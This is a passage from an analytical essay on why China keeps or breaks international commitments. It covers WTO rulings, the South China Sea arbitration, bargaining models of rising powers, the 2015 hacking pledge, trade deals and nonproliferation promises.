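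China defended the import monopoly under a WTO exception for measures needed to protect public morals. In December 2009, the Appellate Body accepted that China could invoke the exception but found that it had not shown the monopoly to be necessary, because the government could review content itself and let other companies import it. The ruling did not restrict censorship itself, but it removed one of the tools that officials used for it.

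China took until 2011 to comply for most of the goods. Several ministries had issued the rules jointly and had to revise them together. China then dropped the restrictions on importing books, newspapers and recordings but kept the two measures that covered films. Zhou attributes the failure to remove the film measures to resistance from the state companies involved, citing a 2014 article by Xiaowen Zhang and Xiaoling Li on the politics of China's compliance. In February 2012 the two governments agreed that China would instead admit more foreign films on terms that gave the studios a share of ticket sales, increasing the number from 20 to 34 a year and the studios' share to 25%.

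After five years, the United States had the rule change it had asked for on paper goods and recordings. On films, it had more sales but no right to import. China had kept both its censorship and its film monopoly. It did less than the ruling required, but its compliance was more than nominal, since the film deal was worth real money to American studios. Chinese leaders gave way where they had least to lose and compensated the United States for the rest, as WTO rules allow.

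When China joined the WTO, it promised to abolish export duties on everything outside a short list, with no general exception for conservation. It lost a case over duties and quotas on raw materials in 2012 and another over rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, in 2014. It removed the measures both times. In 2016 the United States and the EU complained about similar restrictions on materials that the earlier cases had not covered, and China removed those too. The rulings bound China only on the measures in each case, and annual duties and quotas are easy to reissue. In April 2025 China introduced export licences for seven rare earths on national security grounds. Because these licences differ from the quotas it abolished, another government would have to bring a new case and answer a new defence.

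A similar pattern has helped Chinese industry. China charged discriminatory fees on imported car parts for about three and a half years during litigation, and by the time it stopped, its car industry was the second largest in the world by output. It later gave electric vehicle makers large subsidies that the earlier ruling did not cover. *How China Outsmarts WTO Rulings in the Wind Industry* (2015) uses the term "convenient compliance" for similar behavior in the wind turbine industry, where Beijing used industrial policies freely and withdrew them when other members objected. Wang studied industries that kept growing after China lost a case, and attributes their growth partly to delays in litigation and partly to the policies that WTO rules still permit.

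Zhou, too, thinks China complied mainly where doing so suited its plans. The measures it dropped had often already served their purpose or conflicted with reforms it wanted anyway. Clarke had expected something like this in 2003, when he argued that Chinese leaders joined the WTO partly to gain leverage over local governments and other domestic opponents of reform. If Zhou and Clarke are right, a ruling against China could sometimes help the officials who wanted to comply.

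### Accepting law while avoiding verdicts

Messingschlager coined the term "selective legalism" for a wider pattern he sees in Chinese diplomacy. China accepts treaties and argues in legal terms, but steers its disputes away from bodies that can issue binding decisions. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, it accepts obligation but restricts delegation.

He identifies several ways in which China does this. It prefers negotiation or political bodies such as the Security Council to courts, and it uses opt-outs to keep sensitive matters away from judges, as it did in 2006 under the law of the sea. It has also begun to build alternatives. In May 2025 China and 32 other states signed a convention in Hong Kong to set up the International Organization for Mediation, where the parties must agree to any outcome. Eight countries had ratified it by October 2025. On the war in Ukraine, China's position paper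 of February 2023 upheld the principles of the UN Charter without calling Russia's invasion a breach of them.

Messingschlager thinks the weaker party is usually worse off when a dispute is settled in private talks instead of court. A small state that wins in court has a public finding that other governments can rally around, even if nobody enforces it. In private talks with China, it has only its bargaining power. He sees Beijing's effort to discredit the South China Sea tribunal as evidence that verdicts matter, since a government that thought them harmless could have ignored the case.

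Trade is a large exception, and Messingschlager's three cases do not cover it. China joined the WTO, where it could not refuse a panel, voluntarily accepted binding appeals in 2020, and had brought 22 complaints by October 2021. This suggests that it objects mainly to rulings on sovereignty, security and responsibility for war. But it has also avoided a ruling on trade. In 2016 it brought a case against the EU for continuing to treat it as a non-market economy, a status that makes it easier to impose anti-dumping duties, and it later suspended the case before the panel had published a ruling. According to Williams, it reportedly did so partly because it feared a finding that it had failed to keep its own commitments.

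The usual reply is that other great powers do the same. Williams describes China's flexible attitude to international law as fairly unexceptional, and much evidence supports this view. The United States urges China to follow the rules of the law of the sea convention but has never joined it. When the International Court of Justice agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels there, the United States withdrew from the proceedings and then rejected the 1986 judgment. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain accepts the court's general jurisdiction. Britain, France and Russia have used the law of the sea convention's opt-out for at least some kinds of dispute.

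This counters the charge that China is unusually lawless. It does not undermine Messingschlager's claim that verdicts constrain governments, because powerful states would hardly all work so hard to avoid verdicts that had no effect. Unlike the others, China led the creation of a permanent organisation for mediation between states. But mediation is a lawful way to settle disputes under the UN Charter, and it is too early to tell whether the new organisation will draw cases away from courts.

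### The 2002 declaration on the South China Sea

China does not always argue for the looser reading of a text. In November 2002 it signed a declaration on conduct in the South China Sea with the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The parties "undertake to resolve their territorial and jurisdictional disputes by peaceful means", through negotiations between the states directly concerned. They also promised self-restraint, including not settling people on uninhabited reefs and islands. The declaration set up no court or penalty.

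When the Philippines began its arbitration in 2013, China relied on this text to try to stop it. In a position paper of December 2014, it argued that "undertake" creates a legal obligation and that the two countries had bound themselves to settle their disputes by negotiation alone. Under Article 281 of the law of the sea convention, a tribunal cannot hear a dispute if the parties have agreed on another method that excludes further procedures. On this reading, the Philippines had broken that obligation by going to arbitration.

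The tribunal rejected the argument in its decision on jurisdiction in October 2015. To determine whether the parties intended to create legal obligations, it looked at how they had negotiated the text and what they did afterwards. In August 2000, during the talks, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson had described the planned document as political, not legal. Years of later talks on a fuller code of conduct also suggested that the parties regarded the declaration as a first step. The tribunal concluded that the declaration was a political document and was never meant to be legally binding. It added that the result would have been the same even if the declaration had been binding, since negotiation had not settled the dispute and nothing in the text ruled out arbitration.

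The word "undertake" gave China a reasonable argument, since the International Court of Justice has treated it as a sign of obligation in treaties. But China's own statements from 2000 are strong evidence against that argument. By 2016 Beijing maintained that a declaration it had once called political was legally binding, and that an award made under a treaty it had ratified was void. In both cases it preferred the reading that kept the dispute in bilateral talks, where it had the advantage over each rival. In 2017 China made the opposite change on the Sino-British Joint Declaration, describing what it had treated as a treaty as a historical document.

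China's conduct under the 2002 declaration also varied with how specific the wording was. In 2013 it began a building programme on reefs it already held, so it could say that it had kept the specific promise not to settle uninhabited ones. Building on that scale is hard to reconcile with the general promise of self-restraint, but the declaration set no limit on building.

### Which dimension matters most

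| Commitment | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO tariff cuts | Binding | High | WTO panels | Completed by 2010 |
| WTO ban on most export duties | Binding | High | WTO panels | Broken until members complained |
| WTO promise to let markets set prices | Binding | Low | WTO panels, never used by 2021 | Disputed |
| Law of the sea, Philippine case | Binding | Mixed | Arbitral tribunal | Award rejected |
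| Joint Declaration on Hong Kong | Binding | Mixed | None | Overridden |
| 2002 declaration | Political, the tribunal held | Mostly low | None | Specific promise arguably kept |

Whether a commitment is legally binding explains very little about whether China keeps it. Five of the six commitments were legally binding, and their outcomes range from full performance to open rejection. China has also ratified several human rights treaties without letting its courts apply them against the state.

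The precision of a commitment explains China's compliance somewhat better than whether the commitment is legally binding. According to Yu, China cut its average tariff from 15.8% to 9.8% by January 2010, as it had promised, and any exporter could check the rate at customs. By contrast, China's promise to let market forces set prices in every sector does not specify how much state involvement is too much, and Chinese and American officials still disagree about whether China ever agreed to become a full market economy. But China has also broken precise rules. The ban on export duties was very clear, yet China was still violating it in 2009, nearly eight years after it took effect.

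China changed its policy on export duties after other members brought the matter to a panel, though the rule and the countries involved had stayed the same. The car parts and publications cases followed a similar course, as did many of the 15 matters that ended in a settlement, where the prospect of a ruling was often enough. This is the best evidence that legal form affects Chinese conduct, and it favours delegation as the explanation. It also suggests that a precise promise has more effect when a third party can judge compliance, because a panel then has something definite to apply.

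But delegation failed in the South China Sea. The tribunal there had the same formal authority over China as a WTO panel. However, it was ruling on waters that Beijing regarded as bound up with its territory, and it could not authorise the Philippines to impose a penalty. At the WTO, every ruling carries the threat of retaliation, although none of the 27 completed matters in Zhou's list reached that stage. Trade cases alone therefore cannot separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the threat. A clearer test would be a binding verdict, with no penalty attached, on something China could easily concede, but none of these disputes provides one.

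## Relative power, leverage and the chance of being caught

If power explains compliance, China would keep its word when the other side has leverage, meaning the ability to punish a breach, and a fair chance of detecting one. The threat of retaliation behind WTO rulings, which the South China Sea award lacked, would matter more than the subject of a promise or its legal form. China would also become less reliable as it gains strength, especially in keeping promises it made when it was weaker.

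### How a rising state outgrows a promise

Political scientists developed the main theory of such promises to explain wars. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* that because war is costly, there should almost always be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Rational leaders can still fail to reach one because they may hide or exaggerate their strength, or because they may face a commitment problem, in which both sides want a bargain now but one of them will have reason to break it later.

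Fearon works this out for a rising state and a rival that divide a prize worth 1 in every period. Each period the rising state makes a demand, and the rival accepts it or goes to war. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ today and with a higher probability p₂ from the next period on, and both sides know it. While it is weak, the rising state would happily promise to keep its later demands modest. Once it is strong, it does better by demanding as much as the rival would concede to avoid a war, and no higher authority can hold it to the promise. Even if the rising state gives up the whole prize today, the rival gains by attacking at once when

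δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here δ is the weight on the future, as in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, and c is the rival's cost of war. The rival fears the terms it would have to accept in a later peace, not a later attack. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or deceitful. Fearon suggests that before 1914 Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise after the Russian army had grown.

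Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in several kinds of war that Fearon had treated separately. What matters is how far and how fast power shifts, compared with what fighting would waste. For patient states, a bargain fails if

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of victory and d is the share of the prize that a war destroys. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, an expected shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. The weaker state can try to buy time with concessions spread over several years, but its rival knows that it will stop paying once it is strong enough. A slow shift is less dangerous because the two sides can adjust their terms as they go.

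Most governments that doubt a rising partner's promise have options short of war, such as declining the deal, asking for payment up front, or withholding something the partner wants. Britain had few of these options when it negotiated over Hong Kong, since its lease on most of the territory ran out in 1997. China's promise covered the years after the handover, when Britain would already have given up control of the territory, its only real leverage. In Fearon's model, the problem of trusting a rising state's promise would disappear if the declining state could bind itself to resist later demands, but Britain could not do this. After the security law of 2020, it offered many Hong Kong residents a route to citizenship but imposed no major economic penalty on China.

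Still, Beijing could have overridden the Joint Declaration well before 2020 at little risk from Britain. The shift in power made this possible, but the protests of 2019 better explain why Beijing chose to do it. Powell warns that "commitment problem" becomes a catch-all label if every failed bargain has a different cause. The term is useful only where a foreseeable change in power or incentives gave one side a reason to renege.

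### When cheating pays

The same reasoning extends to promises that nobody would fight over. Suppose that a state gains *g* in every period in which it cheats. The other side detects the cheating with probability *q* per period, and from then on the cheat loses *k* in every period. Compliance pays as long as

g ≤ δqk/(1 − δ)

This condition is an illustration, not an estimate for any real agreement. It adapts the tariff condition of Downs and colleagues by making the punishment permanent and adding a chance that nobody notices the breach. The condition is the same whether the state plans to cheat once or to keep cheating until the other side catches it.

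If *g* = 1 and δ = 0.9, losing *k* in every later period is equivalent to losing 9*k* today. When *k* = 1 and the other side has a one-in-five chance of noticing (*q* = 0.2), the expected penalty is 1.8, which is more than *g*, so the state keeps its pledge. If *q* falls to 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.9 and the state cheats. Halving *k* instead has the same effect. A heavier penalty can therefore make up for poor monitoring, unless the state is sure nobody will notice.

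Temporary penalties deter much less than permanent ones. With the original numbers, a penalty lasting two periods creates an expected loss of about 0.34. Even certain detection would raise that only to 1.71, slightly less than the expected loss from a permanent penalty with a one-in-five chance of detection.

The loss *k* can also change after the two sides have agreed. It covers lost trade, sanctions and damage to reputation, and some of it should shrink as a growing economy needs its partners less. Suppose that *k* starts at 1 and falls by 5% each period. If the state assumes each time that today's *k* will last, the expected penalty drops below the gain after twelve periods. If it foresees the decline, this happens after only four, because most of the punishment would come later, when it hurts less. A state that expects to become strong can therefore have reason to break a promise before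 it is strong.

The chance of detection, *q*, depends on whether the injured government notices that something has happened, works out who did it and is willing to say so. A threat also counts for less if the government making it might not carry it out. If there is only an even chance that a penalty will follow detection, the effect is the same as halving *k*.

### Outside options

China's power has grown overall, but its dependence on other countries varies widely by issue. The political scientists Kastner, Pearson and Rector use that variation to explain why China helps to build some international arrangements and leaves the work on others to other countries. They focus on its outside options, meaning how well it would do if the arrangement failed or went ahead on worse terms. They argue that a rising power invests more when its outside options are poor and tends to free ride when they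 are good.

Their book, *China's Strategic Multilateralism* (2018), applies the argument to Central Asia, nuclear non-proliferation, global finance and climate negotiations. It also considers whether other governments see the rising power's contribution as indispensable. A rising power with good outside options can hold out for better terms if the others cannot succeed without it. If they can, threatening to stay away achieves little, and the rising power does better to accept the existing rules and contribute modestly.

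Leverage helps explain some of the commitments above. China badly wanted secure access to foreign markets when it joined the WTO, which helps explain why it accepted such detailed obligations. Its emissions were so large that any serious climate agreement had to include it, so it was well placed to hold out for a target of its own choosing. Peacekeeping is harder to explain this way. UN missions could have gone ahead without Chinese troops, and China had little to lose if they failed, yet it contributed heavily.

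The theory deals mainly with what a state contributes to shared arrangements, and is less useful for predicting whether a state will secretly break a promise. But it does show that a country's partners need not lose leverage evenly as it grows richer and stronger, because it may still depend heavily on one of them for one product. Some proposals for getting China to keep its promises follow from this, including the argument by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that a wider American lead in AI would make China comply.

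### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property through hacking for commercial advantage. Washington had been putting pressure on Beijing for more than two years. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, begins with the company's own 2013 report, which traced years of corporate theft to a unit of the Chinese army. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. Obama authorised sanctions against hackers in April 2015. By the end of August the press was reporting that his officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. A week before Xi arrived, Obama told American executives that the measures would seriously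 strain relations if China did not change course.

FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests, and counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into U.S. networks. According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), the company saw more than 70 active intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. It had followed 60 to 70 groups in 2013, but only 13 of them broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story in Fortune, reported a 90% fall in two years and said that Beijing appeared to be keeping its pledge.

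The decline in intrusions began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made the pledge, so it is hard to credit the pledge for it. Intrusions dropped further in the run-up to Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassing headlines. FireEye concluded that the agreement was only one point in a change that had been under way for years.

American pressure is a more likely cause of the decline than the pledge, since the decline began within weeks of the indictments. But there are at least two other possible causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hacking units under tighter control. He was also running an anti-corruption campaign against officials and officers who used state resources for their own purposes, which could have stopped units from stealing secrets for private clients regardless of American threats.

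The dates don't show which of these mattered most. China put its military hackers under a new command, the Strategic Support Force, on the last day of 2015, too late to have started the decline. But Xi had launched the anti-corruption campaign by January 2013, and in February 2014 he set up and led a central internet security body. FireEye also found no coordinated change among the groups. One kept using the same tools against chemical companies throughout, while another seems to have stopped attacking targets in the United States and broken into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. An order from the top to honour the pledge should have produced a more uniform change, unless Beijing controlled many of the hackers only loosely. FireEye thought state direction varied considerably between them.

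Kevin Mandia, a FireEye executive, said the threat of sanctions was one of several causes that had "all contributed to a positive result", according to a Reuters story on NDTV. A senior Obama administration official said the government was not yet ready to declare China in full compliance.

The caution was reasonable, because the number of intrusions is a poor measure of compliance with this promise. The pledge banned theft for commercial gain but not ordinary spying. Hackers who copy navigation software from an American company might want it for a missile or for a manufacturer, and FireEye could rarely see what happened to the files. It also saw only the networks that its customers and sensors covered. It described the remaining threat as "less voluminous but more focused", so a fall in break-ins need not mean an equal fall in stolen secrets. A government that wanted to cheat without being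 caught would have reason to use fewer, better hackers, and from outside this would look much like keeping the promise.

Any improvement did not last. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking dozens of companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said the campaign broke the 2015 commitment. Washington had already begun putting tariffs on Chinese goods that July, partly over the theft of technology, so Beijing could no longer expect to avoid a penalty by limiting its hacking. But the theft may well have resumed before the tariffs, in which case they were partly a response to the breach.

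This is modest evidence for the power explanation. A specific, imminent threat came before the promise, and pressure from the indictments onward at least coincided with fewer intrusions. The evidence that the promise itself changed anything is much weaker.

### Phase One: a breach that anyone could see

The Phase One trade deal, which Trump and Vice Premier Liu He signed in January 2020, was easy to monitor because American trade statistics would show whether China had bought what it promised. China agreed to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels, for a total of $502.4 billion, according to The Wire China (2022).

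China bought $288.8 billion, or 57% of the total. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics who tracked the purchases throughout, concluded that China had bought none of the extra $200 billion. It fell about $14 billion short of repeating its 2017 purchases for two years. Bown had already found that China missed its 2020 goods target by more than 40%.

Much of this has innocent explanations. Bown told Semafor in 2026 that the commitments had been "completely unrealistic". The pandemic began as the deal took effect, and FreightWaves' *Grading Trump's China trade deal* adds that shortages of transport capacity held back American farm exports. The Los Angeles Times' *How China took Trump to the cleaners in their big trade deal* (2020) points to swine fever, which had cut China's demand for soybeans as animal feed. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump's trade deal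 with China* (2022) notes that both sides also left most of their tariffs in place. China's tariffs made American goods more expensive for the Chinese buyers who were supposed to buy more of them.

An unrealistic target can't fully explain the shortfall, because China's purchases did not even return to their earlier level. The pandemic and the tariffs can explain that, though Beijing could have lowered its own tariffs. It is hard to say how much more China would have bought if it had made a determined effort.

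Leverage was weak as well, even though everyone could see the shortfall. The deal had no outside judge, and if consultations failed, the injured side's remedy was to raise tariffs. But Washington had already put tariffs on most Chinese goods, and China had no clear prospect of getting them removed by buying more soybeans. The Biden administration, which took office halfway through the two years, kept those tariffs and did not add new ones over the missed targets. In the condition above, *q* was close to 1 and *k* was close to zero.

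Phase One therefore fits the power explanation, but it fits the managerial view of Chayes and Chayes about equally well, since the Chinese government did not fully control the outcome. A similar shortfall in calmer conditions, with a realistic target and a believable penalty, would distinguish between the two explanations. Before the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026, Bown suggested that a Board of Trade, through which the two governments would keep in touch about purchases, could help ensure that the purchases took place.

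### The 2025–2026 truce and China's own leverage

By 2025 China could threaten to restrict rare earth supplies that Washington could not easily replace. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) cites International Energy Agency figures for 2024, when China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths and produced 91% of the refined output. China made an even larger share of finished permanent magnets, which go into weapons and electric vehicles.

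In October 2025 China greatly widened the rare-earth controls it had introduced in April, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Trump threatened a 100% tariff from 1 November, but he and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October and agreed a one-year truce.

Reporter.gr's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία με ερωτηματικά*, a Greek account of CNBC reporting, sets out the terms. China would pause the October controls for a year. Trump would cut the tariff he had tied to the fentanyl trade from 20% to 10%. Washington would also postpone its 29 September rule blacklisting subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Both sides would suspend their port fees on ships.

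US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China would buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year for three years, but China's Commerce Ministry said only that the two sides would expand trade in farm products. If Beijing bought less, it could say that it had never publicly promised that amount.

In September 2026 Bessent announced that the truce would continue from 10 November to 10 January 2027, and the two governments formally extended their measures in November. The American estimate below of the shortfall in farm purchases comes from Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

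| Undertaking | Side | Record by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the October 2025 rare-earth controls | China | Paused and extended, but Washington complained of delayed supplies |
| Buy more American farm goods | China | $17 billion behind schedule, by Washington's count in September |
| Suspend a 24% tariff on American goods | China | Suspended and extended; a 10% tariff remained |
| Suspend action against Chinese shipping | United States | Suspension extended |

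China kept its promises not to apply measures it had already published, but did less well on promises to deliver or buy goods. In early November Bessent urged China to carry out its Busan commitments "fully and immediately", and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, singled out farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals. A former senior US official told The National that some people in the government believed China had "overpromised and underdelivered". These accounts are all American. Beijing had complaints too, and objected to new American sanctions on two Chinese companies over their alleged links to Cuban oil shipping.

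Fearon's argument would lead one to expect delays in rare earth shipments. He noted that states often bargain over sources of power, such as strategic territory, and that giving one up weakens a state in every later negotiation. Rare earths are somewhat similar, because if China shipped them freely, American firms could build up stocks and Washington would have less to fear from the next round of controls. China could also slow shipments without openly breaking its word, because the Busan pause covered the October controls but left the April licensing rules in place. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University who used to advise China's Foreign Ministry, was confident that the United States could not end its dependence on Chinese supplies in the two months of the extension and would have to come back and ask for magnets. Finance.ua reports that Beijing treats this dependence as a source of leverage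 in trade talks.

China's leverage makes American threats less effective. Tobin Marcus, an analyst at Wolfe Research, told CNBC that Beijing had used its rare-earth controls and its soybean embargo to press the United States into lowering tariffs. If Washington expects a shortage of magnets whenever it punishes a Chinese breach, it will punish fewer breaches, and *k* falls. By that reasoning, China should be more willing to miss its purchase targets now than it would have been to ignore the threat of sanctions in 2015.

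But China's leverage also protects it against American breaches. A government that can punish the other side has less reason to fear being the only one to keep a deal, so it may be more willing to enter one. The short extensions may help too. Powell's condition depends on how much power shifts in each period, and in two months neither side can do much to end its dependence on the other. Neither has to trust a promise for longer than that. The drawback is that neither can rely on the promise when planning further ahead, and Greer said that Beijing had wanted a longer period of stability than the three to six months Washington first considered.

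### How far China followed American conduct

During the truce, China's moves closely matched American ones. China introduced its first rare-earth controls in the month Trump launched his trade war and widened them ten days after the American rule on subsidiaries. It paused the wider controls when Washington postponed the rule. In November 2026 both governments extended their concessions to the same date.

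Negotiators had agreed most of the later moves together, so the matching dates don't show who was responding to whom, or that China simply keeps its promises as long as the United States does. American conduct also affects how much China buys, apart from any decision in Beijing to keep or break a promise. Bown estimated that without the trade war, China would have bought nearly 60% more American goods in 2025, worth about $90 billion, as Sun (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post. China's own retaliation caused some of the lost trade, but a government that starts a trade war should expect to sell less even to a partner that intends to keep its promises.

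In the hacking case, China responded more to American pressure than to American example. Washington already said that it did not steal trade secrets to help its own companies, so it made no new concession in 2015 for China to copy. Beijing made its pledge under an American threat that it could still avert by changing its behaviour. By contrast, China had little reason to think that keeping the Phase One deal would remove the tariffs in force at the time.

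After the United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body, China joined the interim appeals arrangement, although it has also taken advantage of the vacancy. Following the American example more closely would have put at risk China's dealings with its many other trading partners in the organisation.

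## Reputation and status abroad

A government that breaks a promise can suffer even if the injured party never retaliates, because other governments may trust or respect it less. Political scientists call either loss a reputational cost. Losing trust makes the next agreement harder to get, and leaders who want other countries to admire theirs may care about losing respect even when they are not seeking an agreement. Either concern could explain why China keeps some promises that nobody can enforce.

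### Trust and future agreements

In *How International Law Works* (2008), the law professor Andrew Guzman treats a state's reputation as other governments' estimate of how likely it is to keep its commitments. A state that others expect to keep its promises gets more in return for them, while a state with a poor reputation has to offer better terms, accept closer monitoring or go without the agreement.

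A hypothetical calculation, which is not Guzman's, illustrates how much one breach might damage China's reputation. Suppose a partner thinks there is an 80% chance that China is a reliable state, which keeps 90% of its promises, and a 20% chance that it is an unreliable one, which keeps 50%. The partner then expects China to keep 82% of its promises. If China breaks one, the partner lowers the chance that it is reliable to 44% and expects it to keep only 68%.

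How much trust China loses by breaking a promise depends on what the partner expected of that particular promise. When territory is at stake, the partner may think that even a reliable state would break its word 45% of the time. A breach then lowers the partner's estimate of the chance that China is reliable only from 80% to 78%, and the partner still expects China to keep about 81% of its ordinary promises. So China may have lost little trust by rejecting the South China Sea award, because few governments had expected it to give way there.

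### Image as a motive of its own

Alastair Iain Johnston's *Social States* (2008), a study of China in international institutions from 1980 to 2000, describes a process he calls social influence. A government cooperates to win praise from other states and avoid being shamed by them, even if its leaders have not changed their minds about the rule. Praise and shame have more effect when more states are watching and when the government sees those states as its peers.

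Rosemary Foot, in *Chinese Power and the Idea of a Responsible State* (2001), shows that China and Western governments disagreed about what made a state respectable. During the 1990s China's leaders came to care about their country's image as a responsible great power. They largely meant a state that respected sovereignty and the UN Charter, while Western governments increasingly also judged states by how they treated their own people.

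Concern for image is hard to distinguish from concern for future deals, because a country that others admire may also reach agreements more easily. Johnston therefore looked for a case in which China gave up something valuable without being paid or threatened.

### Why China signed the test ban

Johnston's main example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, however small. Talks began in Geneva in January 1994. China conducted 45 tests in all, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so a ban would lock in its disadvantage in test data just as it was developing smaller warheads. According to Johnston, China's weapons scientists and military had reason to oppose the treaty.

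In the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, China at first wanted an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers had once hoped to use for excavation, and rules that would make on-site inspections difficult to launch. It also carried out six tests during the talks. By the summer of 1996 it had dropped its demand for the exemption and settled for a rule that 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council must approve an inspection. It held its last acknowledged test on 29 July, began a moratorium the next day and signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

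Johnston argues that Chinese leaders gave way because almost every other government would have seen China as the spoiler if it had held out. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text that September by 158 votes to 3. He found no convincing evidence that Washington had used inducements or coercion to get China to sign, and Chinese specialists told him the decision was largely about the country's image.

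The decision has other possible explanations. The six tests may have given the weapons scientists most of the data they needed, in which case the treaty required fairly little of China. Johnston replies that the ban still hurt China, because the United States was much better at maintaining and improving weapons by computer simulation. Beijing may also have wanted to stop India from testing, or to repair relations with Washington after the Taiwan Strait crisis of March 1996.

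The sceptics' best argument rests on the treaty's terms. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and India, one of the 44, had already said it would not sign. China could therefore expect praise for signing without having to admit inspectors soon. China has still not ratified the treaty, and neither has the United States, so for now China need only avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. But China did end its acknowledged tests, which was a real concession if Johnston is right about what the scientists wanted.

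The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines suggests a limit to social influence. More than 120 states signed it within days after it opened for signature, but China stayed out, as did the United States, Russia and India. China seems to yield to a large majority more readily when no other major power is holding out with it.

### Nuclear and missile exports

China has made promises about nuclear and missile exports since the 1980s, which gives a longer record to test. It had condemned the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as discriminatory. American officials believed that China helped Pakistan design a nuclear weapon in the early 1980s, but in 1984 Premier Zhao Ziyang said that China did not help other countries develop such weapons. China joined the treaty in March 1992.

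Concern for its image probably had a lot to do with China's decision to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. France had announced in June 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers outside the treaty. Joining also required little of China, because the treaty allows those five to keep their weapons.

China made most of its promises about exports in bargaining with the United States. Several concerned the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement among governments that restrict missile exports. The MTCR has no verification system.

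| Date | Chinese promise | Related American move |
|---|---|---|
| November 1991 to February 1992 | Observe the MTCR guidelines | Lifted missile sanctions of June 1991 |
| October 1994 | Export no ground-to-ground missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km | Lifted missile sanctions of August 1993 |
| May 1996 | Give no help to nuclear facilities outside international inspection | Imposed no sanctions over magnets sold to Pakistan |
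| October 1997 | Start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran | Opened the way for American nuclear exports to China |
| November 2000 | Help no country to develop nuclear-capable missiles, and publish export controls | Waived sanctions over past missile transfers |

Some of these promises closed gaps in earlier ones. China had said that its M-11 missile fell short of the MTCR's 300-kilometre limit, but the missile could fly farther with a lighter warhead. The 1994 promise therefore covered any missile "inherently capable" of reaching the limit. American officials had concluded that China sent M-11 parts to Pakistan after its 1992 promise. Some analysts saw the shipment as a response to President George H. W. Bush's sale of F-16 fighters to Taiwan in September 1992.

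Transfers also continued after the 2000 promise. In September 2001 the United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese company for supplying missile parts to Pakistan. In August 2002 China published the missile export rules it had promised, with a licensing system and a control list similar to the MTCR's. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports, in 2004. It later built more reactors for Pakistan. The group's rules would normally forbid this, but China argued that an agreement made before it joined covered the reactors.

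Evan Medeiros's *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) traces China's nonproliferation policies from 1980 to 2004 and finds that American diplomacy had a significant and lasting influence on them. Sanctions and offers of technology made proliferation a higher priority for Beijing. Repeated talks also helped form a community of Chinese specialists, some of whom came to see proliferation as a danger to China itself. Medeiros treats China's wish to look responsible as a real motive alongside American pressure. The timing of China's promises to limit exports supports his account of the pressure, since Washington was offering or withholding something each time. Concern for its image seems to explain the treaties China joined better than it explains these promises.

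Chinese companies have been less restrained than the state. According to a Congressional Research Service paper from May, reported in The Washington Times (2026), the Chinese government had stopped direct involvement in nuclear-related proliferation and in transfers of complete missile systems, but Chinese entities had continued to proliferate. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) notes that Washington had sanctioned three entities in China the year before over missile-related goods for Iran, North Korea and Syria.

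A concern for image could produce this split, because other governments blame Beijing more directly for a missile that the state sells than for parts that a trader ships. Weak enforcement may also explain some of the split. But American prosecutors charged one Chinese trader, Li Fangwei, in 2009 and again in 2014 over his dealings with Iran, and the Chinese authorities very likely could have stopped him once Washington had named him publicly.

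### The alleged test of 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test ban.

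Earlier American statements had been vaguer. In 2019 the State Department said that China had "probably" conducted several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, but did not conclude that it had broken the ban. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 edition for offering little evidence. The U.S. State Department (2025) reported no new problems with testing moratoria but remained concerned about China and Russia, citing their lack of transparency and earlier findings. That edition covered 2024, so the absence of any mention of June 2020 is only weak evidence against the later claim.

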